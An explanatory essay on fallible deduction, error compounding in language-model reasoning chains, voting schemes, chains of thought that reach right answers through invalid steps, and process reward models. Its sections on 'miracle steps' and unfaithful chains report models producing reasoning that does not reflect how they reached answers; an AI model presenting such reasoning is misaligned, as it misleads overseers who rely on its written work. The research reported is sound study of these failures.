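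Lasonen-Aarnio (2008), in *Single Premise Deduction and Risk*, argues that this retreat fails because deducing is itself risky. In her example, knowledge requires avoiding false belief in at least 90% of the relevantly similar situations. Someone correctly believes that she will be 175.9 cm tall in a week, and deduces that her height will be between 175 and 176 cm. She has taken a hormone that might make her grow, so her first belief is true in 90% of similar situations, and she reasons correctly in 90% of them. The two risks are independent, so her first belief and her reasoning are both correct in only 81%. In 18%, exactly one of them is wrong, and she ends up with a false belief about her height. So she knows the premise and deduces competently, but does not know the conclusion.

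Lasonen-Aarnio adds that a long chain can fail in the same way even when it starts from a mathematical truth, because a very slight risk of error at each inference can add up over many inferences. She proposes restricting closure to cases where the combined risk from the premises and the deduction is small.

She argues that principles about deduction should not be limited to ideal reasoners, who never make mistakes, because we want to know how fallible people gain knowledge by deduction, just as we want to know how they gain it by sight. We wouldn't answer a sceptic about perception with a theory that applied only to people with perfect eyesight.

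Schechter, in *Rational Self-Doubt and the Failure of Closure*, makes a related argument about justified belief. Suppose a thinker performs an extremely long series of simple deductions, each from the conclusion of the one before, and makes no mistake. He knows that he is prone to errors, so he ought to suspect that he has made one somewhere, and he should not be confident of the final conclusion. But if each deduction preserved justification, as closure requires, he would be justified in believing that conclusion. Schechter concludes that closure must fail for some of the deductions, even though there is nothing wrong with any of them. Because the argument depends on the thinker's reasonable estimate of his own fallibility, it applies even to someone who is in fact extremely reliable.

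Timothy Williamson, who defends closure, holds that the author in the preface paradox knows the combined claim but doesn't know that she knows it. A defender can likewise say that self-doubt about the long deduction undermines only the thinker's belief about his belief. Schechter answers with a case from Adam Elga. A pilot has correctly calculated which way to turn, but learns that at this altitude she is probably suffering from hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning without the sufferer noticing. She would be irresponsible to rely on the calculation without checking it. The defender might say that her belief is justified and that she merely has an excuse for checking. Schechter replies that an excuse would explain why she may check, but not why she is at fault if she doesn't.

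A different defence adapts an argument from David Lewis. A way of reasoning seems incoherent if it requires you both to use a rule and to distrust it, so perhaps nobody can rationally doubt their own basic rules. Schechter suspects that this argument is wrong, and he also thinks it misses the main worry. A solver who fully trusts modus ponens can still wonder whether she has misapplied it on line 300.

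The derivation is still valid. The pilot's figures entail her answer, so her hypoxia does not make the answer any less probable *given* those figures. It does give her reason to doubt that she has worked out correctly what they entail. The philosophical dispute is about when a person may rely on a derivation, and Schechter's position on that seems stronger, since a calculation that the pilot has good reason to distrust is a poor basis for steering a plane, even if it is correct.

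Hume feared that every check on our reasoning would need another check, until no belief was left. Schechter rejects this because a check can show that we were too cautious as easily as too confident, and because we have limited resources and must stop checking at some point. He also notes that mathematicians check proofs extensively and compare the results with examples and expert intuition. Their confidence in a long proof does not depend on one person getting every step right on the first attempt.

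### Must long model chains fail?

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has used the product rule to argue that autoregressive language models, the usual kind, are doomed. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each based on the text so far. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reproduces the argument from his slides. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, "assuming independence of errors".

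Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that, at an error rate of 1%, this probability halves about every 70 tokens. A 700-token answer would be correct less than once in 1,000 attempts. Miranda accepts the algebra but notes that it assumes a constant error rate, independent errors, and a model that never recovers from an error. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked in reply whether the process might correct itself.

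Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, begin with the same formula but draw the more hopeful conclusion that small gains in per-step accuracy can greatly lengthen the chain a model can complete. If a model has accuracy p per step and never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is ln(s)/ln(p). For s = 50%, that is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and about 693 at 99.9%, so an improvement of less than one percentage point makes the chain ten times longer.

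They then tested whether the error rate is constant. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But without a chain of thought, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

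Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns. With a fully correct record, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. Inserting more wrong answers made the models do worse, and making the models bigger did not help. The researchers use the term self-conditioning for this tendency of a model to make new mistakes more often when its own earlier mistakes are in the text.

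This result is evidence against LeCun's assumptions, but it doesn't make the outlook much better, because a chain is less likely to recover if each mistake makes others more likely than if mistakes are independent. However, self-conditioning cannot cause the first mistake in a chain, because there is no earlier mistake to imitate. It therefore explains why runs kept going wrong after their first mistake, but not why so many went wrong within 15 turns.

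It also disappeared in models that reason before answering. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught the models to aim for success on the task instead of continuing the pattern in the text. Alternatively, the models may have worked out each turn afresh, since their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers.

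Reasoning also let models complete longer chains of steps in a single turn. Without a chain of thought, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5, a reasoning model from 2025, could add 2,176 numbers, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432. If errors were independent and never corrected, GPT-5's result would require an accuracy of about 99.99% per step. This estimate is imperfect because a model can add numbers in groups instead of taking 2,176 steps in sequence.

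### What correction does to the arithmetic

Miranda proposes replacing the assumption that errors are permanent with a model in which a chain is either on track or off track. At each step, a chain that is on track goes wrong with probability e, and a chain that is off track recovers with probability r. The share of chains on track settles at r/(r + e), where as many chains recover as go wrong at each step. With e = 1% and r = 20%, that share is about 95%, whether the chain has 100 steps or 10,000. Under LeCun's formula, the share would be 37% after 100 steps and practically zero after 10,000.

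The 37% from LeCun's formula is the chance that no step was ever wrong, while the 95% from the two-state model is the chance that the chain is right when it stops. The second is often more relevant for a reasoning model, because mistakes it withdraws don't make the final derivation wrong. Miranda suggests fitting both formulas to data on how success falls with length, to see which describes real systems better.

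Recovering from a mistake depends on noticing it. A formal proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow, so the model can try that step again. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would need about 101 step attempts, on average, to complete a 100-step proof, and the finished proof would contain no invalid steps. Most verifiers let some mistakes through and reject some valid steps, which leads to extra attempts.

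Where no checker exists, a system can ask the model several times and take a vote. If the model gets a step right 99% of the time and its tries are independent, at least two out of three will be right with probability

0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 ≈ 99.97%

Over 100 steps, taking a majority vote among three attempts at each step raises the chance of a flawless chain from 37% to 97%, for three times the work. If the system instead runs the whole chain three times and votes only at the end, the chance that at least two of the chains are flawless is about 30%, lower than for a single chain. This may be why Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting did little to lengthen the chains their models could complete in one turn.

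*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied step-by-step voting to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. Earlier work had found that the reasoning models of the time, when they wrote out the whole solution, usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

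The new system, MAKER, gave each move to a separate call to the model. The call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. MAKER kept sampling answers for each move until one was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p on each vote and competes with a single wrong answer, it wins with probability

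pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

This is because swapping every right vote for a wrong one, and vice versa, turns any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead into one that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as probable as the swapped one. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so it is also the odds of the right answer winning.

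MAKER used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training, whose error rate on these moves was around 1 in 1,000. With k = 3, the formula gives an error rate of about 1 in a billion, so a million moves would all be right about 99.9% of the time. MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The value of k needed for a given overall success rate grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

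The formula assumes that repeated tries fail independently. A preliminary test was consistent with this, since in two runs over the same 10,000 random positions the model never got the same one wrong twice. In the full task, however, a few moves were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. If errors were independent, the first two votes would both be wrong on at most one or two moves. The researchers counted considerably more when they accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. They reduced the number by discarding such answers and sampling again, because both faults tended to be signs that the model was confused.

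MAKER shows that a long chain can succeed despite a high error rate per attempt, but the task suited the method unusually well because the prompt supplied the strategy, every move was about equally simple, and identical answers were easy to count. A step in a proof may have many correct wordings, and choosing the step may take insight that no prompt can supply. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a language model to judge which answers are equivalent, and they leave open whether every important problem can be broken down into steps that are easy enough.

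Voting also works only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model gets a step right 40% of the time, and its wrong answers are all the same, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of getting that step right to 23%.

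## How often do models reach correct answers through invalid steps, and why?

Human graders have found flawed reasoning in between about 8% and about half of the solutions in which a language model reached the right answer. The share depends mostly on how hard the problems are for the model, and partly on how strict the graders are. Voting on final answers doesn't reduce the share, because a flawed solution with the right answer counts the same as a sound one.

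### Measured rates

The 8% comes from Minerva, a mathematical language model from Google. Lewkowycz and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, read a sample of its solutions to MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. About 8% of the correct answers came with faulty reasoning, and the share rose with difficulty. (Uesato and colleagues were measuring trace errors on easier word problems in the same year.)

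Reading solutions by hand is slow, so later researchers automated it. In *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the human step labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step* and used it to score ten models' solutions to MATH. They counted a solution as flawed if its worst step scored below 0.25. The false positive rate ranged from 16.5% to 40.6%, and levelled off at about 20% as accuracy rose. They also read solutions from two of the models by hand and found rates of 29.2% and 28.3%, compared with 29.8% and 31.3% from the scorer. Because they had used the same readings to help choose the 0.25 threshold, this agreement is weaker evidence that the scorer is accurate.

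Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, used human graders to identify false positives, which are solutions that reach the correct answer through invalid steps. Inference scaling means spending more computation on each problem, for instance by sampling up to 256 solutions and letting a reward model pick one. Accuracy rose with more samples, but it remained lower when judged by reading the solutions than when judged by the answers alone. The false-positive rate also rose with the difficulty of the problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, had a lower rate than the general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B, which is nearly fifty times its size but more often skipped steps or made logical errors.

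One of the Llama model's solutions to a problem from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has seven headed steps that describe plans to count the cases, derive a formula, simplify it and calculate a ratio. The steps contain no formula or calculation, but the last line gives the correct answer, 245. In another example, a Qwen model had to find the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. It gave the sum as 3.318 instead of about 3.847, but the whole-number part is 3 either way. The graders were allowed to overlook minor errors that did not affect the answer, and a different grader might have overlooked this one.

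A little algebra explains why harder problems produce more false positives. Suppose a model writes a sound chain with probability s, and an unsound chain ends in the right answer with probability g. Sound chains always end in right answers, so the share of correct answers that are false positives is

(1 − s)g / (s + (1 − s)g)

If g is 5%, this share is 0.6% for problems on which the model reasons soundly 90% of the time, 17% where it does so 20% of the time, and 49% where it does so 5% of the time. The share rises because more of the chains are unsound, while each unsound chain's chance of reaching the correct answer stays at 5%.

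The formula also offers one explanation for the levelling-off that Xia and colleagues found. WizardMath-70B and the later WizardMath-7B-V1.1 had almost the same false positive rate (16.5% and 16.7%), although the later model was much more accurate (31.0% against 18.7%). Solving for g shows that 3.7% of the earlier model's flawed chains ended in the right answer, compared with 7.0% of the later model's. This increase offset the gain from having fewer flawed chains.

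Estimates from 2026 differ. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that 50% to 69% of correct answers from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters rested on flawed reasoning. The problems covered school science, grade-school arithmetic and questions that require combining facts. Reasoning counted as flawed if it received an automatic score below 0.8. The strongest of the three models had the highest rate of flawed reasoning, possibly because it wrote longer chains with more places to lose points. This makes the score a doubtful measure of how often reasoning is invalid.

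*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models' answers were correct more often than their chains by around 16 percentage points, and reports that this gap shrinks for the best and largest models. On the research-level mathematics problems in *IMProofBench* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced complete solutions to 49% of the problems and scored 75% on the final-answer questions that accompany 45 of them. These results show that a model can find many correct answers that it cannot fully prove. The difference between the two figures is not a false positive rate, however, because the two parts test different things and a proof can be incomplete without containing an invalid step.

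### The "Miracle Steps" study

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of how these solutions go wrong. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning, rewarding only its final answers, and then had it attempt 170 competition problems four times each. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro drafted a list of failure types, and four annotators with training in advanced mathematics read the solutions and revised the list.

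| Failure type | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | 34 | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero. The solution is x = 2, so no harm results. |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4. |
| Inductive overgeneralization | 21 | Checks that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that it always is. |
| Miracle steps | 21 | After some confused working, writes the correct x = 1003 with no justification. |
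| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral. The case with the largest area, which the problem asks about, happens to be. |
| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | Finds x = −5 when x is 5, but the problem asks for the absolute value of x. |

A model can reach a correct answer through a subtle coincidence. In one problem, each round reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The model worked backwards but counted each movement as a whole round, so it undid only six movements, or two rounds. Its answer, (−7, −1), was still correct because every two rounds return a point to where it started.

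Human judges found that 152 (38%) of this model's 403 solutions with correct answers were unsound. When we pool its results with those of a second model that the researchers trained differently, the unsound share also rises with difficulty, from 14% on MATH to 41% on AIME and 53% on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems.

The 38% reflects a strict standard. Some of the neglected preconditions are probably gaps rather than invalid steps. If a problem says x is positive, dividing by x is valid whether or not the solver mentions that x is nonzero. Errors that don't change the outcome may also be in steps the answer doesn't depend on. These two categories make up 49 of the 131 failures in the table, so a grader who excused both would find a rate of about 24%.

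In the same study, false positives inflated a common benchmark score, pass@N, which is the share of problems for which at least one of N attempts gives the right answer. The verified version counts a problem only if at least one attempt has both the right answer and sound reasoning, as judged by Gemini-2.5-Pro. On AIME 2024 with 1,024 attempts, the standard score was 57.9% and the verified score 26.7%. The set has 30 problems, so the model reached the right answer on about nine of them without ever giving reasoning that was judged sound.

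AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would include the right answer with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or about 64%, which is better than the model's standard score. Wang and colleagues found a similar inflation with their larger models. Pass@N was far above the accuracy of the single solution that a reward model selected, but most of the difference disappeared when humans read the solutions.

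The verified score, by contrast, is probably too low. Gemini missed only 8 of the 152 unsound solutions, but it rejected 41 of the 251 that humans had accepted. A problem for which the model wrote only one or two sound solutions could therefore fail verification.

To find out where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most probable answers. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. They included it for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the other false positives.

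They consider several explanations. The problems were not easy for the model, which solved fewer than 20% of the harder ones on a single attempt even with a chain of thought. Blind guessing would also do much worse, since 64 different whole numbers below 1,000 include a given answer only 6.4% of the time. The model might have used features of each problem to narrow the range, and its candidates did differ from problem to problem. But it did about as well on OlympiadBench, where answers include formulas and functions that are much harder to narrow down. The researchers conclude that it had probably memorised many of the answers during its initial training on large amounts of text. When a derivation fails, the model can then jump to an answer that it already knows, and a reward for correct answers reinforces the jump. (They also trained a model with a reward for sound working, which reduced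 miracle steps by 71%.)

This explanation of miracle steps is plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that the evidence is only a correlation. The comparison may also rest on very few cases. The table has 21 miracle-step solutions, so a difference of 20 percentage points is about four solutions. It would help to know how often the model could recall the answers to problems it solved soundly, because if that figure were also near 83%, recall would not be specific to miracle steps.

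The researchers then tried 32 problems on four leading models of 2025, with one attempt per problem and human judges. Among the correct answers, the share with unsound reasoning was

- 4 of 29 for GPT-5 (14%)
- 8 of 27 for Gemini-2.5-Pro (30%)
- 11 of 26 for Claude 4 Sonnet (42%)
- 12 of 25 for o4-mini (48%).

These rates are not typical for those models. The researchers chose the 32 problems because the small model had reached the right answer to each at least once in 32 attempts, and every time through unsound reasoning. The answers to these problems are therefore unusually easy to reach that way. The high figure for o4-mini may partly reflect that it often left out steps, which made its solutions hard to judge.

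The leading models' solutions failed mostly because they were incomplete. On a problem about the last digit of a sum, solutions from two of the models stated without proof that a quantity repeats because it had the same value at 1 and at 21. On another problem, all the models' solutions omitted some of the possible orders of four points on a line. An examiner would deduct marks for these errors, but they are much less serious than giving an answer with no working.

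### Do answers depend on the written steps?

If a model can recall an answer directly, its written steps may have contributed little to it. Researchers test this by changing a step and checking whether the final answer changes. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, started from reasoning chains in which a model had answered correctly. They altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. The altered step might contain a wrong number or confidently assert a wrong answer. This table gives the share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer.

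| Model | Grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) | Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | Hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

On grade-school arithmetic, Gemma reached the right answer in 94.5% of cases without mentioning the error in the altered step. Each of these continuations is a false positive solution that the experimenters created deliberately, and its answer did not come from the wrong number in that step.

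The harder the task was for the model, the more often the error spread. When Jia and Mu altered numbers in difficult multi-step arithmetic, 64.5% of Gemma's continuations went wrong. They attribute nearly all the variation to difficulty, but the kind of error also mattered a great deal on that task. False statements in words led to wrong answers only 18.6% of the time. An error seems to do the most damage when the model has to use what was changed. The figure for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high. The automatic labels put the rate at 44%, but human graders who read a random sample of Gemma's continuations put it at 24%. The graders still found more spreading there than on multiple-choice knowledge questions (15%) or grade-school arithmetic (none).

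The DeepSeek model in the last row learned from a model that had reinforcement learning for reasoning, and errors spread less in its chains. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, found wide differences among 13 models when they supplied the first part of a solution to a grade-school problem and put an arithmetic error in it. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on average. It fell by 58 points for the weakest model, Ministral 3B, and by 7 for GPT-5.2, and it did not fall at all for Claude Sonnet 4.5. (With 100 problems per test, differences of a few points mean little.)

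In one example, GPT-4o-mini received a solution stating that 42 + 14 = 54. It halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28, a simple case of a propagated error. Given a different faulty solution, Gemini 3 Flash pointed out the "typo" and recalculated. Mistral Large recalculated without saying which line was wrong, so the error remained in its final text even though its answer did not depend on it.

The same model can look much more robust in one of these experiments than in the other. Llama-3.1-8B lost 35 points in *Fragile Thoughts*, but only 12.4% of its continuations went wrong on the same set of problems in Jia and Mu's experiment. There, the model was continuing its own chain on a problem it had already solved. In *Fragile Thoughts*, it was completing someone else's solution, which it may have treated as correct. Changing the result of a calculation, as Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal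 did, may also do more harm than changing one of its inputs.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, ran the largest of these experiments, with about 2.9 million chains from nine open reasoning models. They interrupted each model's own correct chain at five different points. The interruptions included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia and the start of a chain on an unrelated topic. The models then continued eight times from each interruption. Nearly all of them still reached the right answer most of the time, although the smallest did noticeably worse. The strongest stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps, with some reasoning of their own in between. The researchers used only problems that all nine models had solved, so this robustness may not extend to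 problems at the limit of a model's ability.

Recovery usually began with an expression of doubt, such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right." Such sentences made up about 15% of undisturbed chains and became more frequent straight after an interruption. Recovering from a wrong step typically made the rest of the chain 10% to 30% longer.

The most harmful change was having another model reword the chain so far without changing its content. This lowered accuracy more consistently than adding false statements did. The rewording removed most of the expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style, often with much shorter chains. An argument's validity does not depend on its tone, so the models were evidently responding to something besides the argument.

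Another test by von Recum and colleagues suggests that recovery depends more on the model that continues a chain than on the text already written. A model with 1.5 billion parameters usually recovered on 65.3% of problems when it continued its own interrupted chains, and on only slightly more, 67.1%, when it continued chains by a much stronger model, QwQ-32B. When QwQ-32B continued the small model's chains, it recovered on 97.1%.

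### Learning from invalid reasoning

In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) tested whether a language model learns anything from the logic of the examples it sees. They gave it a few worked examples before each task from BIG-Bench Hard, and examples with logically invalid reasoning improved its performance almost as much as valid ones. The benefit of such examples therefore does not come mainly from their logic. They may simply prompt the model to write out intermediate steps in its own way. We can't tell from the experiment whether those steps can be invalid too.

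Stechly and colleagues (2025) went further in *Beyond Semantics* by corrupting the training data. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how the A* search algorithm had explored it, and the correct path. Because A* follows fixed rules, a program could check every step of the records the models wrote. Even models trained only on correct records sometimes produced an invalid record followed by a correct path.

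The researchers then trained models on records from different mazes, so the intermediate steps had nothing to do with the problem. These models found correct paths about as often as the ones trained on the right records, and did better on some unfamiliar types of maze. Either the models learned to ignore the content of the records, or the records helped in some way that didn't depend on their apparent meaning.

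### Argument or computation?

We can read a chain of thought as an argument, in which each line gives a reason for a later one, or as part of a computation. A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, and later tokens can draw on what it worked out for earlier ones. Writing a long chain therefore lets a model do more calculation and store intermediate results. On this second reading, the text doesn't have to form a valid argument.

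The maze experiment is the best evidence for the computational reading because it separates the usefulness of the text from its meaning. The effect of rewording a chain also supports this reading, as does a result described in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). According to the essay, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that between 30% and 60% of the steps in leading open reasoning models had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics problems.

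However, models often do use the written reasoning. GPT-4o-mini answered 27 because the text contained 54. Reasoning models identify false statements in their own chains and explain what is wrong with them. In Sinha and colleagues' addition task, models could add far more numbers with a chain of thought than without one. The chain helps in such tasks because it contains running totals, and a wrong total leads to a wrong answer unless the model notices it.

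The two readings conflict less than they seem to. When a model can find the answer without the text, its chain may contain errors that change nothing, but when it needs the text to keep track of results, the parts it uses have to be correct. For arithmetic, those parts look much like the steps of an argument. This fits Jia and Mu's finding that errors spread more on tasks that were harder for the model. The maze result is harder to reconcile with this explanation. It shows that a model can learn to write meaningless intermediate text, but it comes from small models that had never learned any human language, so it is weaker evidence that models trained on human explanations usually do this.

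Researchers call a chain faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. A chain can be valid without being faithful, as when a model remembers the answer 14 and then writes a flawless derivation of it. It can also be faithful but invalid, as when a model reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the 6s and shows that step. Experiments that alter steps provide evidence about faithfulness, while a grader who reads the solution judges its validity.

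Rewarding correct answers doesn't directly encourage models to write valid steps or faithful ones. Pavel Izmailov, a New York University professor who also works with the reasoning team at the AI company Anthropic, doubts that current methods lead reasoning models to write faithful chains. NYU Tandon's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that he told Quanta "the chances are not very high". But a grader can judge whether a derivation is valid without knowing how the model found it, just as a referee can check a proof without knowing how the mathematician found it.

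## What does a process reward model measure, and is it validity?

A process reward model learns to predict the labels in its training data, so what it measures depends on how developers labelled the steps. Human graders judge usefulness as well as correctness. Automatic labels usually estimate the chance that a model continuing from the step will reach the right answer. These labels mostly agree with validity on easy problems but can differ greatly from it on hard ones.

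### Human labels

Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. A step was a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if the solver could no longer reach the correct solution without undoing it. This produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

This rule can fail a valid step. Suppose that after step 4 of the running example, 5x = 2(3x − 7), the solver multiplies both sides by zero and writes 0 = 0. The step is valid, but the new line contains no information about x, so the solver has to go back to step 4. An annotator could reasonably call that a major mistake. The rule can also pass an invalid step. The solver who decided that the denominator was 35 because it was a multiple of 5 reasoned invalidly but wrote nothing false, and the step led straight to the right answer, so there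 was nothing to undo.

Lightman and colleagues describe the labels in PRM800K, their dataset of human step labels, in two slightly different ways. In the main text, neutral is for ambiguous steps, such as a poor suggestion that is technically valid. The graders' instructions, described in the first section, require a neutral step to be correct, reasonable and easy to verify. The line 0 = 0 would be neutral by the main text's description, but a grader following the instructions might call it unreasonable and mark it negative. A correct multiplication of two twelve-digit numbers in a single line is valid, but the instructions make it negative because it leaves out the steps a reader would need to check it easily.

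When the PRM picked one solution per problem, the answer was correct for 78.2% of problems if neutral steps counted as good and 77.4% if they counted as bad, so the treatment of neutral steps mattered little for that purpose. The comparison doesn't show how many valid steps the graders marked negative.

The choice of solutions also affects what a PRM can learn. The researchers mostly showed graders solutions that scored well under the current PRM but had a wrong answer, because these were sure to contain a mistake the PRM had missed. Only about 14% of the solutions in the dataset reached the correct answer. The graders therefore saw few false positives, which are solutions that reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning. Step labels are most useful for these solutions because an answer key would mark them correct.

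### From step scores to a solution score

To rank whole solutions, developers have to combine the step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them and interpret the product as the probability that every step is correct. Others use the lowest step score.

The product of the step scores is the probability that every step is correct if each score is the probability that a step is correct *given that all earlier steps are correct*. This is the exact rule from the section on approximately valid steps. PRM800K suits it well because the labels stop at the first error, so every labeled step follows only correct steps. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the same product, but with the probability that each step is correct without conditioning on the earlier steps. That version is exact only under a further assumption,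 such as independent errors.

Uesato and colleagues label each step by whether all the steps so far are correct, so the score of the last step already covers the whole solution and there is no need to multiply the step scores. Multiplying them would count any doubt about step 1 again at every later step.

Even for a PRM trained on PRM800K, the product of the step scores only approximates the probability that every step is correct. The PRM scores each step from the text up to that point, so a contradiction in step 6 cannot lower the score of step 3. Lightman and colleagues also found that their large PRM was slightly biased towards positive labels.

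The product and the minimum can rank two solutions differently:

| | Step scores | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 0.95 for each of six steps | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Solution B | 0.99, 0.99, 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

B ranks higher by the product of its step scores, and A ranks higher by the minimum. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are correct, the product is the probability that every step is correct, so B is more likely to be flawless. If the scores are unconditional probabilities and we don't know how the errors depend on each other, we can't tell which is more likely to be flawless. A's chance could be anywhere from 70% to 95%, and B's from 83% to 85%, with the union bound giving the lower end of each range and the minimum score giving the upper end. The minimum is exact only if the weakest step is wrong whenever any step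 is wrong.

Lightman and colleagues found little difference between scoring a solution by the minimum of its step scores and by their product. Their PRM picked a correct answer for 77.6% of problems with the minimum and 78.2% with the product. They note that the product slightly penalises long solutions. Some penalty is justified, since a longer solution has more places to go wrong. But if a PRM gives even trivial steps only 0.98, adding 20 of them cuts a solution's product by about a third.

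Both formulas are stricter than logic in one respect, because they penalise a bad step even if the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Most errors in reasoning models' chains of thought are in such steps, so a low score for the worst step is weak evidence against the derivation.

### Monte Carlo labels

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the human graders with random sampling, which statisticians call the Monte Carlo method. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To label a step, a model called the completer continues the solution from that step N times, and a script checks the final answers. If c of the N continuations are correct, then

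- soft label = c/N
- hard label = 1 if c is at least 1, and 0 otherwise.

They used eight continuations per step. The table applies the method to two steps, with counts invented for illustration. In the first, the solver in the running example forgets to double the 7. The second is a correct first move in simplifying tan 100° + 4 sin 100°.

| Step | Valid? | Correct continuations | Soft label | Hard label |
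|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x = 6x − 7 | No | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| (sin 100° + 4 sin 100° cos 100°)/cos 100° | Yes | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |

The slip gives x = 7, which makes the fraction 7/14. A completer that checks its answer will find that this is not 2/5 and correct the mistake. The trigonometric step is valid, but most continuations from it fail because the solution needs several more identities and it is hard to tell which. The invalid step therefore gets a much higher soft label than the valid one, and both get the same hard label. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because any threshold that rejects the slip also rejects the valid step.

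The count of one in eight may even be too high. The trigonometry problem comes from Lightman and colleagues, whose generator solved it in 0.1% of attempts. If a valid first line leaves that chance unchanged, there is a 99% chance that all eight continuations will fail and the line will get a hard label of 0.

Monte Carlo labels therefore estimate the chance of success from a given point, which reinforcement learning calls the *value* of that point. This chance depends on the completer. A stronger one may raise the label of the trigonometric step from 1/8 to 8/8 without changing whether the step is valid. Wang, Li and colleagues found that larger completers produced labels closer to human ones, and that a completer did markedly worse if its training data left out the questions it was labelling.

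They also compared hard labels with human judgements of 160 steps from grade-school problems. The labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and became less accurate with more continuations. If a completer has a 5% chance of reaching the right answer from an invalid step, at least one of eight continuations will succeed 34% of the time, and at least one of 64 will succeed 96% of the time. A language model gives some probability to almost any text, including a sentence that withdraws the last step and starts again, so with unlimited samples nearly every step would get a hard label of 1.

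Too few samples cause the opposite error, in which a valid step is labelled wrong. If each continuation from a valid step has a 10% chance of success, eight continuations will all fail 43% of the time. As the number of samples grows, soft labels converge to the chance of success rather than the step's validity.

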